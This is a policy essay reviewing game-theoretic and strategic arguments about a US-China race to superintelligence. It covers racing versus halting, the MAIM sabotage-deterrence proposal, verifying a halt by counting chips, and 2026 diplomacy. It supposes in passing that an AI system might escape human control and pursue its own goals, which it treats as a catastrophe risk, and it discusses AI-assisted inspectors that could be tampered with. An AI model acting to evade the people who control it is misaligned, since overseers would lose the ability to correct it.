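Supporters of racing reply that slowing AI would also slow safety research, because safety researchers need advanced models to study and may soon use them to help do the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Much safety research also consists of tests for dangerous abilities, which are of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when its model fails. Aschenbrenner's plan allows for a pause, but it is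 doubtful that the leader would choose to take it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think winning the race may bring less power than it seems to, because there may be no single level of AI that defeats everything below it. A country with level-30 AI might dominate one with level-15 AI but not one with level-29 AI. To dominate its rivals, a country would then need a large lead, and they would have longer to reduce that lead by theft or sabotage. An intelligence explosion could create such a lead quickly, but it would also make it more likely that no human controlled the leading system.

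### Two kinds of dilemma

Many arguments for racing treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, a thought experiment that originated at RAND in the 1950s, according to RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). The police hold two partners in crime and invite each to betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both betray than if both stay silent. Similarly, two states might both prefer a joint halt to a race, yet each would gain by racing whether or not the other halted. Both states racing is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone.

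Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side does best by matching its rival's choice to halt or race. Both sides halting and both sides racing are equilibria, so the difficulty is for each side to be confident enough that the other will halt. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, uses an older name for this game, the stag hunt.

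An invented example shows how the same two states can be in either game. Suppose each state values winning at 100, losing at −50, a joint halt at 0 and catastrophe at −1,000. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The table shows one state's expected payoff under two assumptions about the danger.

| Outcome | Catastrophe risk 5% if one races, 10% if both do | Catastrophe risk 10% if one races, 12% if both do |
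|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 0 | 0 |
| It races, the rival halts | 45 | −10 |
| It halts, the rival races | −97.5 | −145 |
| Both race | −77.5 | −98 |

The 45, for instance, is the expected value of a 95 per cent chance of gaining 100 and a 5 per cent chance of losing 1,000. With the lower risks, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With the higher risks, a state whose rival halts does better to halt too, getting 0 instead of −10, which makes the game a trust dilemma. The game changes from the first kind to the second when the risk from a single racer passes about 9.1 per cent.

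The example counts against Katzke and Futerman's claim that both countries would prefer not to develop superintelligence if there were a "non-negligible probability" of war, loss of control or political upheaval. In the example, a state would still race despite a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, which is far from negligible. To deter a state, the danger has to be large compared with what the state hopes to win.

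Even in a trust dilemma, a state may need to be very confident that its rival will halt before it should halt too. With the higher risks in the table, it should be at least 82 per cent sure, because halting leaves it 47 worse off than racing if the rival races, and only 10 better off if the rival halts. Katzke and Futerman conclude that checks on an agreement could be "far from perfect", but the payoffs in their own illustration favour restraint much more. They give each state 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for halting alone, so a state need be only 11 per cent sure that its rival will halt. If the risks in the table rose to 15 and 17 per cent, the confidence required there would fall to about 40 per cent.

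Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach their result by adjusting a prisoner's dilemma. They begin with payoffs of 3 each if neither state races, 2 each if both do, 4 for racing alone and 0 for being left behind. They lower the payoff from a mutual race to 1 because of the risks, and the payoff from racing alone to 3 because the prize is doubtful. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is strictly right, but a state still never does worse by racing than by holding back. It gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Restraint becomes the better reply to a rival's restraint only if a joint halt is worth more than racing alone. They do argue that cooperation brings benefits of its own, and even a small one would break the tie.

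Better safety methods can make catastrophe more likely in these games. Suppose researchers cut the risks from those in the right-hand column of the table to those in the middle. Two states that had trusted each other enough to halt would now both have a reason to race, and the chance of catastrophe would rise from zero to 10 per cent. If the states had been racing anyway, the chance would fall from 12 to 10 per cent. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing safety research with rivals, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. That is good advice if the states are likely to race anyway, but sharing could do harm if it makes racing look safe.

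### Formal models of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave the first formal account of how such a race erodes safety. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much safety work to do, from none to enough to remove the danger. Safety work slows a team down, and the chance of disaster depends on how much of it the winner did.

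The danger can rise with the number of teams, since each has more competitors to beat. It also rises with enmity, meaning how much a team minds losing to another. A team that would be almost as happy with a rival's safe AI as with its own has little reason to skimp on safety. The danger also rises when teams know more about one another's progress. Teams that know they are nearly tied can see that a small cut in safety might decide the race, while teams that know nothing about their rivals' progress can't tell whether a cut would help.

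Abraham, Kavner and Moon's 2025 RAND paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, presents a model that covers both the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma. The model includes the returns AI brings before AGI arrives, and each state's beliefs about the costs and AGI's likely date. The early returns matter because a state might keep developing more capable AI to get them, even if it had doubts about AGI itself.

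Root (2026) is gloomier in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. He begins with a one-off prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which cooperation would bring the most growth but each chooses to sabotage the other. He then adds "wonder weapons" that might follow from an AGI breakthrough, repeated rounds of play and the possibility of striking first. Each addition makes the competition worse. Repetition often helps players cooperate because each can punish the other later for cheating, but that threat deters little if a breakthrough might end the contest. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

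*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines whether two states would agree to a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. In its model, each state either races or pauses. Racing makes a state faster, but a win by a racing state carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, while a win by a pausing state is safe. A joint pause therefore only delays superintelligence, and one of the two states eventually builds it safely. Armstrong and his co-authors had treated a disaster as no worse than losing to a bitter enemy, but this paper allows it to be far worse.

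They find four "strategic worlds":

- **Safe Harmony:** both states pause, because catastrophe would be so bad that racing is not worth it.
- **Trust:** each pauses if it expects the other to pause.
- **Preemption:** both race, because each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses, but the country behind it races because it sees a chance to overtake.

Which world the states are in depends on C, the cost of catastrophe measured against the value of a safe win. A state should pause in reply to a pausing rival if

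C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1, with B = (1 − s) / σ.

Here W is the winner's advantage (from 0 to 1), s is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe (0.85), and P is the state's chance of winning if both states behave the same way. Technological uncertainty, σ, measures how unsure the states are about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. A similar formula gives the higher cost at which a state should pause even if its rival races.

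For two equally matched states with a winner-takes-all prize and σ = 0.1, the formulas give Preemption when catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, Trust when it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, and Safe Harmony above that. If σ doubles to 0.2, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that is less sure what it would take to win gains less from speeding up.

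Subversion bears on whether a long democratic lead would be safe. Suppose the leader would win 95 per cent of the time if both states behaved alike, with the same prize and σ = 0.1. The leader should then pause whatever its rival does. Racing raises the rival's chance of winning from 5 to 19 per cent, and the rival should race if catastrophe is less than about 3.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. If only the rival races, the overall chance of catastrophe is under 3 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both race. This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a long lead is safer than a short one, provided the leader knows how far ahead it is and pauses.

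The model may make pausing look better than it is, because it assumes that a pause removes the danger completely. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent partly on the 2023 survey of AI specialists, in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster. Those answers concern how AI will turn out in general, not how much danger a race adds. The model also has each state choose only once and ends when somebody builds superintelligence, although the loser might later build a dangerous one too.

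### Unknown odds, doubtful leaders and reckless rivals

The games depend on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Governments still can't ignore the risk. A government that thinks the risk from racing alone is equally likely to be 2 or 18 per cent should treat it as 10 per cent, because the expected payoff depends only on the average. In the invented example, 10 per cent is just enough for a trust dilemma. Because the probability is uncertain, two sensible governments could disagree about whether the risk is high enough for one.

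Leaders may also dismiss the danger. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to regard superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to start a war over it but also less likely to take precautions. Even a leader who accepted the risk in principle might grow complacent after early success with alignment, much as governments have come to assume that nuclear deterrence will always work.

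Roussel and colleagues think the perceived danger is rising. They point to the 28 countries that signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI at Bletchley Park in 2023, and to polls in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is good evidence of concern but weak evidence that governments would accept a moratorium, since signing a declaration requires almost nothing of them. Since then, the Trump administration has said it is pursuing "global AI dominance" and has cited the risk of losing ground to competitors as a reason not to regulate.

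Some leaders might believe the warnings and race anyway. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build superintelligence. It sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers a Chinese victory as bad as human extinction, so it builds. An agreement would change that decision only if it brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 per cent. In the invented game, a state that put losing at −1,000 instead of −50 would still prefer a joint halt, but at the higher risks it would need to be 98 per cent sure that its rival would halt, instead of 82 per cent.

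A rival that cares less about catastrophe is a bigger problem. Suppose one ruler values catastrophe at −500, perhaps because he thinks the warnings are exaggerated or expects to lose power anyway. At the higher risks, racing alone is worth 40 to him, and racing is his best choice whatever the other state does. The other state, which still values catastrophe at −1,000, then does better by racing too, since it gets −98 instead of −145. One reckless government is therefore enough to start a race, and a cautious government may also race if it only suspects that its rival is reckless.

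Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, which is the hardest case for opponents of racing. They think no rival is certain to race, because a state can influence its rival by holding back, offering cooperation or threatening consequences. A US government that treats a Chinese decision to race as inevitable may help to bring it about.

### Kreps's argument for speed

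The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in the Perry World House collection, argues that moving quickly to AGI could make war less likely by shortening the period before it arrives. She thinks this period is the most dangerous because states are unsure what their rivals can do and what they intend. States that can't tell a defensive measure from an offensive one assume the worst. Her example is the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty led to repeated US-Soviet crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

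She also expects AGI to help in a crisis. It could forecast the economic effects of sanctions, or warn leaders that a blockade might lead to escalation through a rival's allies. If governments ran separate systems but tested the forecasts with shared methods, they might at least agree on the likely consequences of a move.

Kreps's argument depends on conditions that a real race might not meet. She assumes enough openness for governments and companies to follow one another's progress, through published test results or the amount of compute in use. She admits that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides may fall behind, and that China might prefer secrecy. Competition gives states a reason to hide their progress, so a faster race makes this openness less likely. She also puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away. If it is only a few years away,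 as many AI companies expect, the uncertain period will be short anyway and there is less to gain from shortening it.

Her argument concerns war far more than loss of control. She does consider AI errors that mislead leaders in a crisis, and she recommends testing systems early and agreeing on what to do when they fail. Controlling an AI that pursued its own goals would take much more. The openness she wants could even increase the danger of losing control, because in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, teams take more risks when they know how close their rivals are. Test results that reassured two governments that neither was about to strike could also show them that they were level, and that a little less caution might put one of them ahead.

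## Two ways to stop any state from getting there alone

Opponents of racing hope to convince each state that restraint is in its own interest. Other writers doubt this will be enough. They argue that a state with a chance at a monopoly on superintelligence may take it, and that its rivals could not safely let it succeed. The argument applies to democracies as well as dictatorships, since Beijing would fear an American superintelligence much as Washington would fear a Chinese one. Other states could threaten to sabotage any solo attempt, or all states could agree on limits and inspect one another. No state has yet tried either approach with superintelligence, so the case for each rests mostly on argument and analogy with nuclear weapons.

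### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

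Their argument starts with a state whose rival is close to superintelligence. The rival may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and the system endangers everyone if it doesn't. The state is under threat either way, so it has a reason to act even if it can't tell whether the rival's safety methods work. Promises would not help much. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives the example of Russia, which would not be reassured by American promises that a superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes.

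The threatened state would begin with espionage. It could then move on to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally hostilities that reach beyond AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives two reasons for escalating one step at a time: the target can back down at each step, and the attacker may discover that a mild measure is enough.

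Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think large AI projects are so easy to disrupt that the leading powers are already in this situation. To make it more stable, they want states to say which projects they consider intolerable, build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and accept inspections. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney criticise the paper for blurring a prediction with a recommendation. A commenter defending the paper replies that it contains both, since it says that AI projects are vulnerable now and that states should keep them that way.

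MAIM is only partly like nuclear deterrence. Under MAD a state retaliates after an attack, but under MAIM it attacks a rival that has so far only done research. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says this reverses the Cold War logic, because MAD kept the peace by making a successful first strike impossible. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also expect less of MAIM than of MAD, since it has to hold off a dangerous bid for superintelligence only for some years, until states can verify one another's behaviour.

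### Recognising the moment to act

Progress towards superintelligence may consist of many small steps, none as unmistakable as a missile launch. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose a red line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research with no human involvement. But if AI did 30 per cent of a laboratory's research one year, 50 per cent the next and 70 per cent the year after, there would be no obvious month in which to attack. When Amodei said in September 2026 that AI had begun to speed up its own development, China criticised his essay but did not threaten to stop the work.

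Abecassis adds that a company can approach the line without trying. A model that is better at programming in general will also be better at AI research, and developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. They can also make it more capable after training, for example by giving it better tools. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance. To be safe, it would have to draw the line so broadly that it would be threatening to attack a great deal of ordinary, useful AI development.

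The warning might also come too late. Abecassis thinks fully automated research could produce a decisive capability before a rival noticed and responded. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have the process taking months to years. If it is faster, they say, the inspections that MAIM encourages could support an earlier red line.

But it is unclear how a state would obtain those inspections. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to persuade a rival to open its laboratories. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs to see into the laboratories before it can make a precise threat. The only alternative he sees is to threaten things other than the dangerous project, such as ordinary data centres. A rival would probably treat that as blackmail.

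Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states already spy on each other's technology, and that a deterrent can work without an exact threshold. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack must be to bring a nuclear response, and nobody has used one to take down its power grid. The comparison only partly works, because everyone would notice if the American grid failed, and only the response would be uncertain. With an intelligence recursion, a government might not know whether what it had threatened to punish had happened.

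Even good intelligence could produce many false alarms. Suppose a rival has a 5 per cent chance of starting a recursion in any given year. Suppose also that spies would detect a recursion 90 per cent of the time, but would wrongly report one in 5 per cent of the years without one. Slightly more than half of all alarms would then be false. These figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever the event is rare. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller feared that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

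### What sabotage could achieve

Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would work because frontier AI needs billions of dollars of hardware in huge, hot buildings that companies can't easily put underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile enough for a powerful state to block it for months or years. A country could fix these weaknesses only by spending time and money it would otherwise use to get ahead.

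Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a project but not stop it. Developers watch training closely and can go back to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Computing hardware is spread across many sites and comes from different makers. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but did not stop them. He had never seen attacks of any kind halt development in a run of the exercise, though he notes that the sample is small. Mazarr thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant sites in the other without using nuclear weapons.

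A delay may be enough to prevent a monopoly. If sabotage slowed the leader by a third for 18 months while its rival worked at normal speed, a six-month lead would disappear. Stealing the leader's model could also erase the lead, which is why a defender of MAIM counts theft as a form of it. But narrowing the lead doesn't stop the leader from losing control of its AI. To remove that danger, the saboteurs would have to stop the project altogether and not build the same thing themselves.

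Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also doubt that the threat would change anyone's mind. A state loses its AI project whether it gives in or defies the threat and is successfully sabotaged. If sabotage succeeds 60 per cent of the time, defiance still leaves a 40 per cent chance of reaching superintelligence, while giving in leaves none. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even against a state that defies the threat. The state would have to spend heavily on protection, it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack, and its refusal to negotiate would show others what it intended. They also doubt that a real government would keep going as the attacks got steadily worse. Their doubt is plausible for a government that wants superintelligence for its economic benefits, but much less so for one that believes its survival depends on reaching it first.

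### Threatening a nuclear power

States have repeatedly attacked nuclear programmes they considered dangerous. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the three countries had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's programme before its first nuclear test in 1964 but decided against it, even though China could not yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons. The United States and China now both have large nuclear arsenals, so this history is weak evidence that either would bomb the other's data centres. Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it was already at war with the United States, and the data centres were not on US territory.

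Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore prefer to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. The case for attacking weakens quickly if they doubt that the American project will bring domination or that an attack would prevent it. Suppose, for illustration, that they see a 50 per cent chance of domination and a 40 per cent chance that an attack would prevent it. Attacking then reduces the danger by 20 percentage points. If they consider nuclear war ten times as bad as domination, they should attack only if it adds less than two percentage points to the risk of nuclear war. If they put both chances at 90 per cent, they could accept an increase of a little over eight points.

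A state might attack covertly so that the victim doesn't know whom to blame. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM doesn't depend on identifying the saboteur, because a developer that expects its project to fail has less reason to start it, whoever causes the failure. But a government that can't identify the attacker may blame the wrong country or mistake an accident for an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. They expect governments to accept this as they grasp what superintelligence can do. At present, training a large model is a normal commercial activity, so bombing a data centre to stop it would be hard to justify as self-defence. Abecassis asks why states have not already gone beyond export controls to stop one another's AI development. They may have done so in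 secret, or they may not yet believe that superintelligence is close. If the second explanation is right, MAIM has a serious weakness, because the threat of sabotage becomes credible only once governments are frightened, and by then they will have had little practice at managing it.

### Who would attack first

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND's Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios for preventive war, meaning a war that a state starts now because it expects to be in a worse position later. They judge the probability low in absolute terms, but think a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely to start such a war than a state trying to prevent one. MAIM assumes instead that the state falling behind will attack the leader.

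A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, can use it to attack a rival, and knows that its advantage will shrink if the rival catches up. A state that is behind would have to attack a stronger opponent based on a forecast. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the most dangerous time may come after the breakthrough, when the leading state decides whether to let others develop AGI too. The United States faced a similar choice between 1945 and 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union, which fits their view that preventive wars over AGI are unlikely.

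The danger depends heavily on what leaders believe. In *Import AI 430*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes from this research that although people who work on AI policy want governments to understand how powerful AI could become, a government that fully believes them has more reason to go to war over it. Clark says most people would find it crazy to keep leaders uninformed, but he doesn't think this settles the matter. Leaders who know little about AI may also be more likely to misread a rival's programme, and they are in no position to negotiate limits on it.

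### What Taiwan adds

China claims Taiwan as its territory, and Taiwan's factories make most of the world's most advanced AI chips. The United States has deliberately left unclear whether it would fight to defend the island. A Chinese blockade or invasion would threaten the supply of chips to American AI companies without an attack on American soil.

A blockade of Taiwan would be a slow way to stop a rival, because American companies would still have the chips they already owned. If their stock had been doubling every year, a year without any deliveries would leave them with half the computing power they had planned for. That could matter a great deal if superintelligence were several years away, but it would hardly stop a project a few months from success. A blockade would also do China serious harm, because its own industries use chips from Taiwan and the United States might go to war over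 it. American export controls reduce the first of these harms, since China loses less when the supply of chips it isn't allowed to buy is cut off.

Taiwan also makes a crisis harder to interpret. Washington might mistake a blockade over sovereignty for a move in the AI contest, or the reverse. Abecassis notes that China could move against Taiwan in steps too small to justify a military response, just as a laboratory might approach an intelligence recursion. As the United States builds more chip factories at home, threatening Taiwan will give China less leverage, so a Chinese leader who thought AI would decide the balance of power might want to act early.

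China's leaders show little sign of thinking this way. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see AI as a gradual competition and don't expect a moment of severe strategic disadvantage. Xi raised both Taiwan and AI with Trump in November 2026, but the Global Times article *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports them as separate matters. AI gives China another reason to want control of Taiwan, but there is no good evidence that it is an important one yet.

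### Leaving AI exposed or protecting it

Critics and supporters of MAIM disagree about whether a country should protect its AI industry from attack. Under MAIM, each country leaves its projects open to disruption so that others don't have to fear a sudden breakthrough. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a heavily protected, secret project would invite panic.

Mazarr proposes almost the opposite, under the name Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also disperse and defend its data centres, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, improve its intelligence on the other's progress and prepare its society for AI-assisted attacks by anyone. Frelinger and Mueller likewise want to deter conflict by making the AI industry resilient, since a state has less reason to attack if it expects the attack to fail. Their proposal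 is inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War's nuclear rivalry.

Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly. If AI became superhuman at programming years before it was much use in biology or military command, no single breakthrough would give a country control over the others, and it would be safe to let each side protect its laboratories. If an intelligence explosion gave one country a sudden lead, the same protection would stop anyone from interfering. MAIM offers some insurance against a sudden breakthrough, but if progress is gradual, it creates a danger of war for very little benefit.

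Wildeford and Delaney describe a third policy that they don't consider obviously riskier than badly coordinated MAIM. The United States could protect its AI projects, hide their progress and threaten massive retaliation against any attack. This would keep open the possibility of an American victory, which MAIM gives up, but it would also confirm China's worst fears about American intentions.

### What a halt would have to count

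An agreement to stop before building superintelligence would avoid some of these dangers, but each country would want proof that the others had stopped. Inspectors can't count ideas or software, so they would probably start by counting hardware.

New chips are the easiest part of AI to count, because very few factories can make the best ones and inspectors could record each chip as it leaves. Inspectors would have more trouble with the chips that countries already own. A country that had two million and declared 95 per cent of them would still have 100,000 hidden. Hendrycks and Khoja mention location verification, which would let a chip's owner prove where it is. This would help most with future chips, because manufacturers could build it in.

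Data centres are large, use a lot of electricity and give off heat, so satellites and power records can reveal many of them. Inspectors would also need to know what the chips inside were doing. A country can use the same chips to answer customers' questions, simulate the weather or train a new model, and it might want to continue the first two during a halt. A treaty would have to limit the size of training runs or ban certain kinds, and inspectors would have to read the records of the work or repeat small parts of it to check the records.

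Companies and governments would object to showing foreigners their models and methods, so Hendrycks and Khoja suggest AI-assisted inspection of data centres. In principle, an AI inspector could examine everything and report only whether the operator had broken the rules. But both sides would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the inspector and that it could not leak anything else. They call early work on such methods "promising", but it is still far from a system that a government could rely on for its security.

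Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing, so any fixed limit on hardware would allow more dangerous systems every year. The table shows a hypothetical case in which a forbidden training run needs 100,000 chips today, that number halves every year, and each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling.

| Years after the agreement | Chips needed | Electricity used |
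|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 140 megawatts |
| 3 | 12,500 | 17.5 megawatts |
| 6 | about 1,560 | 2.2 megawatts |
| 10 | about 100 | 0.14 megawatts |

At first, a state that cheated would have to hide a building that used as much electricity as a town. After six years it would need fewer than 2,000 chips, less than 0.1 per cent of a stock of two million, and after ten years the chips would fit in an ordinary office building. If the requirements halved every two years instead, it would still need more than 3,000 chips after ten years.

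A halt would probably slow this decline, because researchers need a lot of computing power to test new methods. Governments could also lower the limit as algorithms improved, but they would eventually have to control machines that universities and ordinary businesses use. They might restrict research on algorithms, but that would be far harder to inspect and would seriously intrude on science. A halt that limits only chips therefore gives safety research time, perhaps enough to catch up, but it can't last indefinitely.

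### Where an agreement could draw the line

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, published a call to prohibit superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues report that the prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, signed the statement. Other proposals are more specific about where governments might intervene.

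| Proposal | What states would give up | What each would need to see | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Development of advanced AI | Chip factories and large concentrations of compute | It delays useful AI as well |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Fully automated AI research, and other destabilising projects | What AI systems are doing inside laboratories | A violation leaves little time to respond |
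| Mazarr | Attacks on each other's AI projects | Rivals' progress, mainly through intelligence | AI development continues |

An early limit is easier to check, but Abecassis, who prefers one, admits that it would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. A late limit lets countries keep using AI to develop new medicines and better software, but a government that discovers a violation may have only months to act. If inspection improves, governments can safely move the limit later. A cautious government would therefore start with limits on chips and relax the rules as its inspectors gained experience, though it would have to persuade its own AI industry to accept the strictest rules first.

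Agreement and deterrence may also depend on each other. A treaty does little if nobody responds to violations, and a country might refuse to sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who called for a moratorium in 2023, wrote that participating countries should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise see the threat of sabotage as a way to bring reluctant states into an agreement and to enforce it. An agreed rule would make it much clearer than under MAIM alone what would trigger a response, because every member would know what it had promised, but attacking a nuclear-armed member would be no safer.

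Any halt also roughly preserves the existing order. The leader keeps its advantages but gives up the chance to extend them, while its rivals gain protection against a decisive breakthrough but lose the chance to overtake it. Wildeford and Delaney object that the United States would also lose the chance to use AI to make the world order more liberal. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank quoted by Roussel and colleagues, warned that a unilateral moratorium would give China "an enormous advantage", citing a plan for superintelligence from the Chinese company Alibaba, backed by more than $53 billion. This warning applies to a ban in one country and much less to a ban that also binds China. Roussel and colleagues argue from their game model that a ban including China could be in each state's interest, but acknowledge that a lack of verification might still prevent it.

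### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The two governments have so far discussed much more modest measures. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to set up further talks on AI, and when they met in Washington in September they created a formal dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place by November, while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and put the exchange in November.

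The American name for the dialogue is misleading because Trump, who dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use his term. The name therefore doesn't show that either government has begun to negotiate about AI far beyond human ability.

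The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he wanted the two countries to use their next meeting, in Shenzhen, to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

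After Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than Xi's November 2024 understanding with Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese account is vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua said Xi had called on both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

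Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails in September, but on 20 November he also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that there were no details of what they would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. By then, the exchange due in November had produced a principle for military AI and a promise of further rules, but no announced system of inspection.

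The incident channel could still reduce some of the dangers of MAIM. If a data centre failed mysteriously during a crisis, one government could ask the other about it before concluding that the failure was an attack. Shared testing methods might also help them agree on which models were dangerous. But a government can lie on a hotline or withhold models from testing, and neither measure would reveal a hidden stock of chips.

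Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, but CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think the new chip restrictions will test a fragile détente. The talks also depend heavily on the two men. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge." Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a halt on superintelligence would have to last much longer.

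## How close China is, and whether it is racing

Trump and Xi have not agreed to anything that would stop either country from building superintelligence. The danger of a Chinese monopoly therefore depends partly on how good China's AI is and how hard its government is trying to get ahead. One doesn't imply the other, because a country with excellent models might use them mainly to run factories, and a country with poor ones might be spending heavily to catch up. There is much better evidence about capability than intent, because anyone can test a model once it is on sale, while outsiders have to infer a government's intentions from its documents, spending and choices.

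### The gap between models

Researchers usually express the gap as a lag, the time since the leading models reached the level a follower has reached today. Epoch AI, a research institute, calculates it from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points.

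These figures compare open models with closed ones, which is only roughly the same as comparing China with the United States. Many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai. But Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories seem to be starting to withhold their best models. If so, a measure based on open models will make China look further behind than it is.

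A lag also doesn't show how long the follower needs to catch up. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. By then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 60. Z.ai might need much longer than 3.4 months to gain the other nine points, or less time if it could copy a developer that had already gained them.

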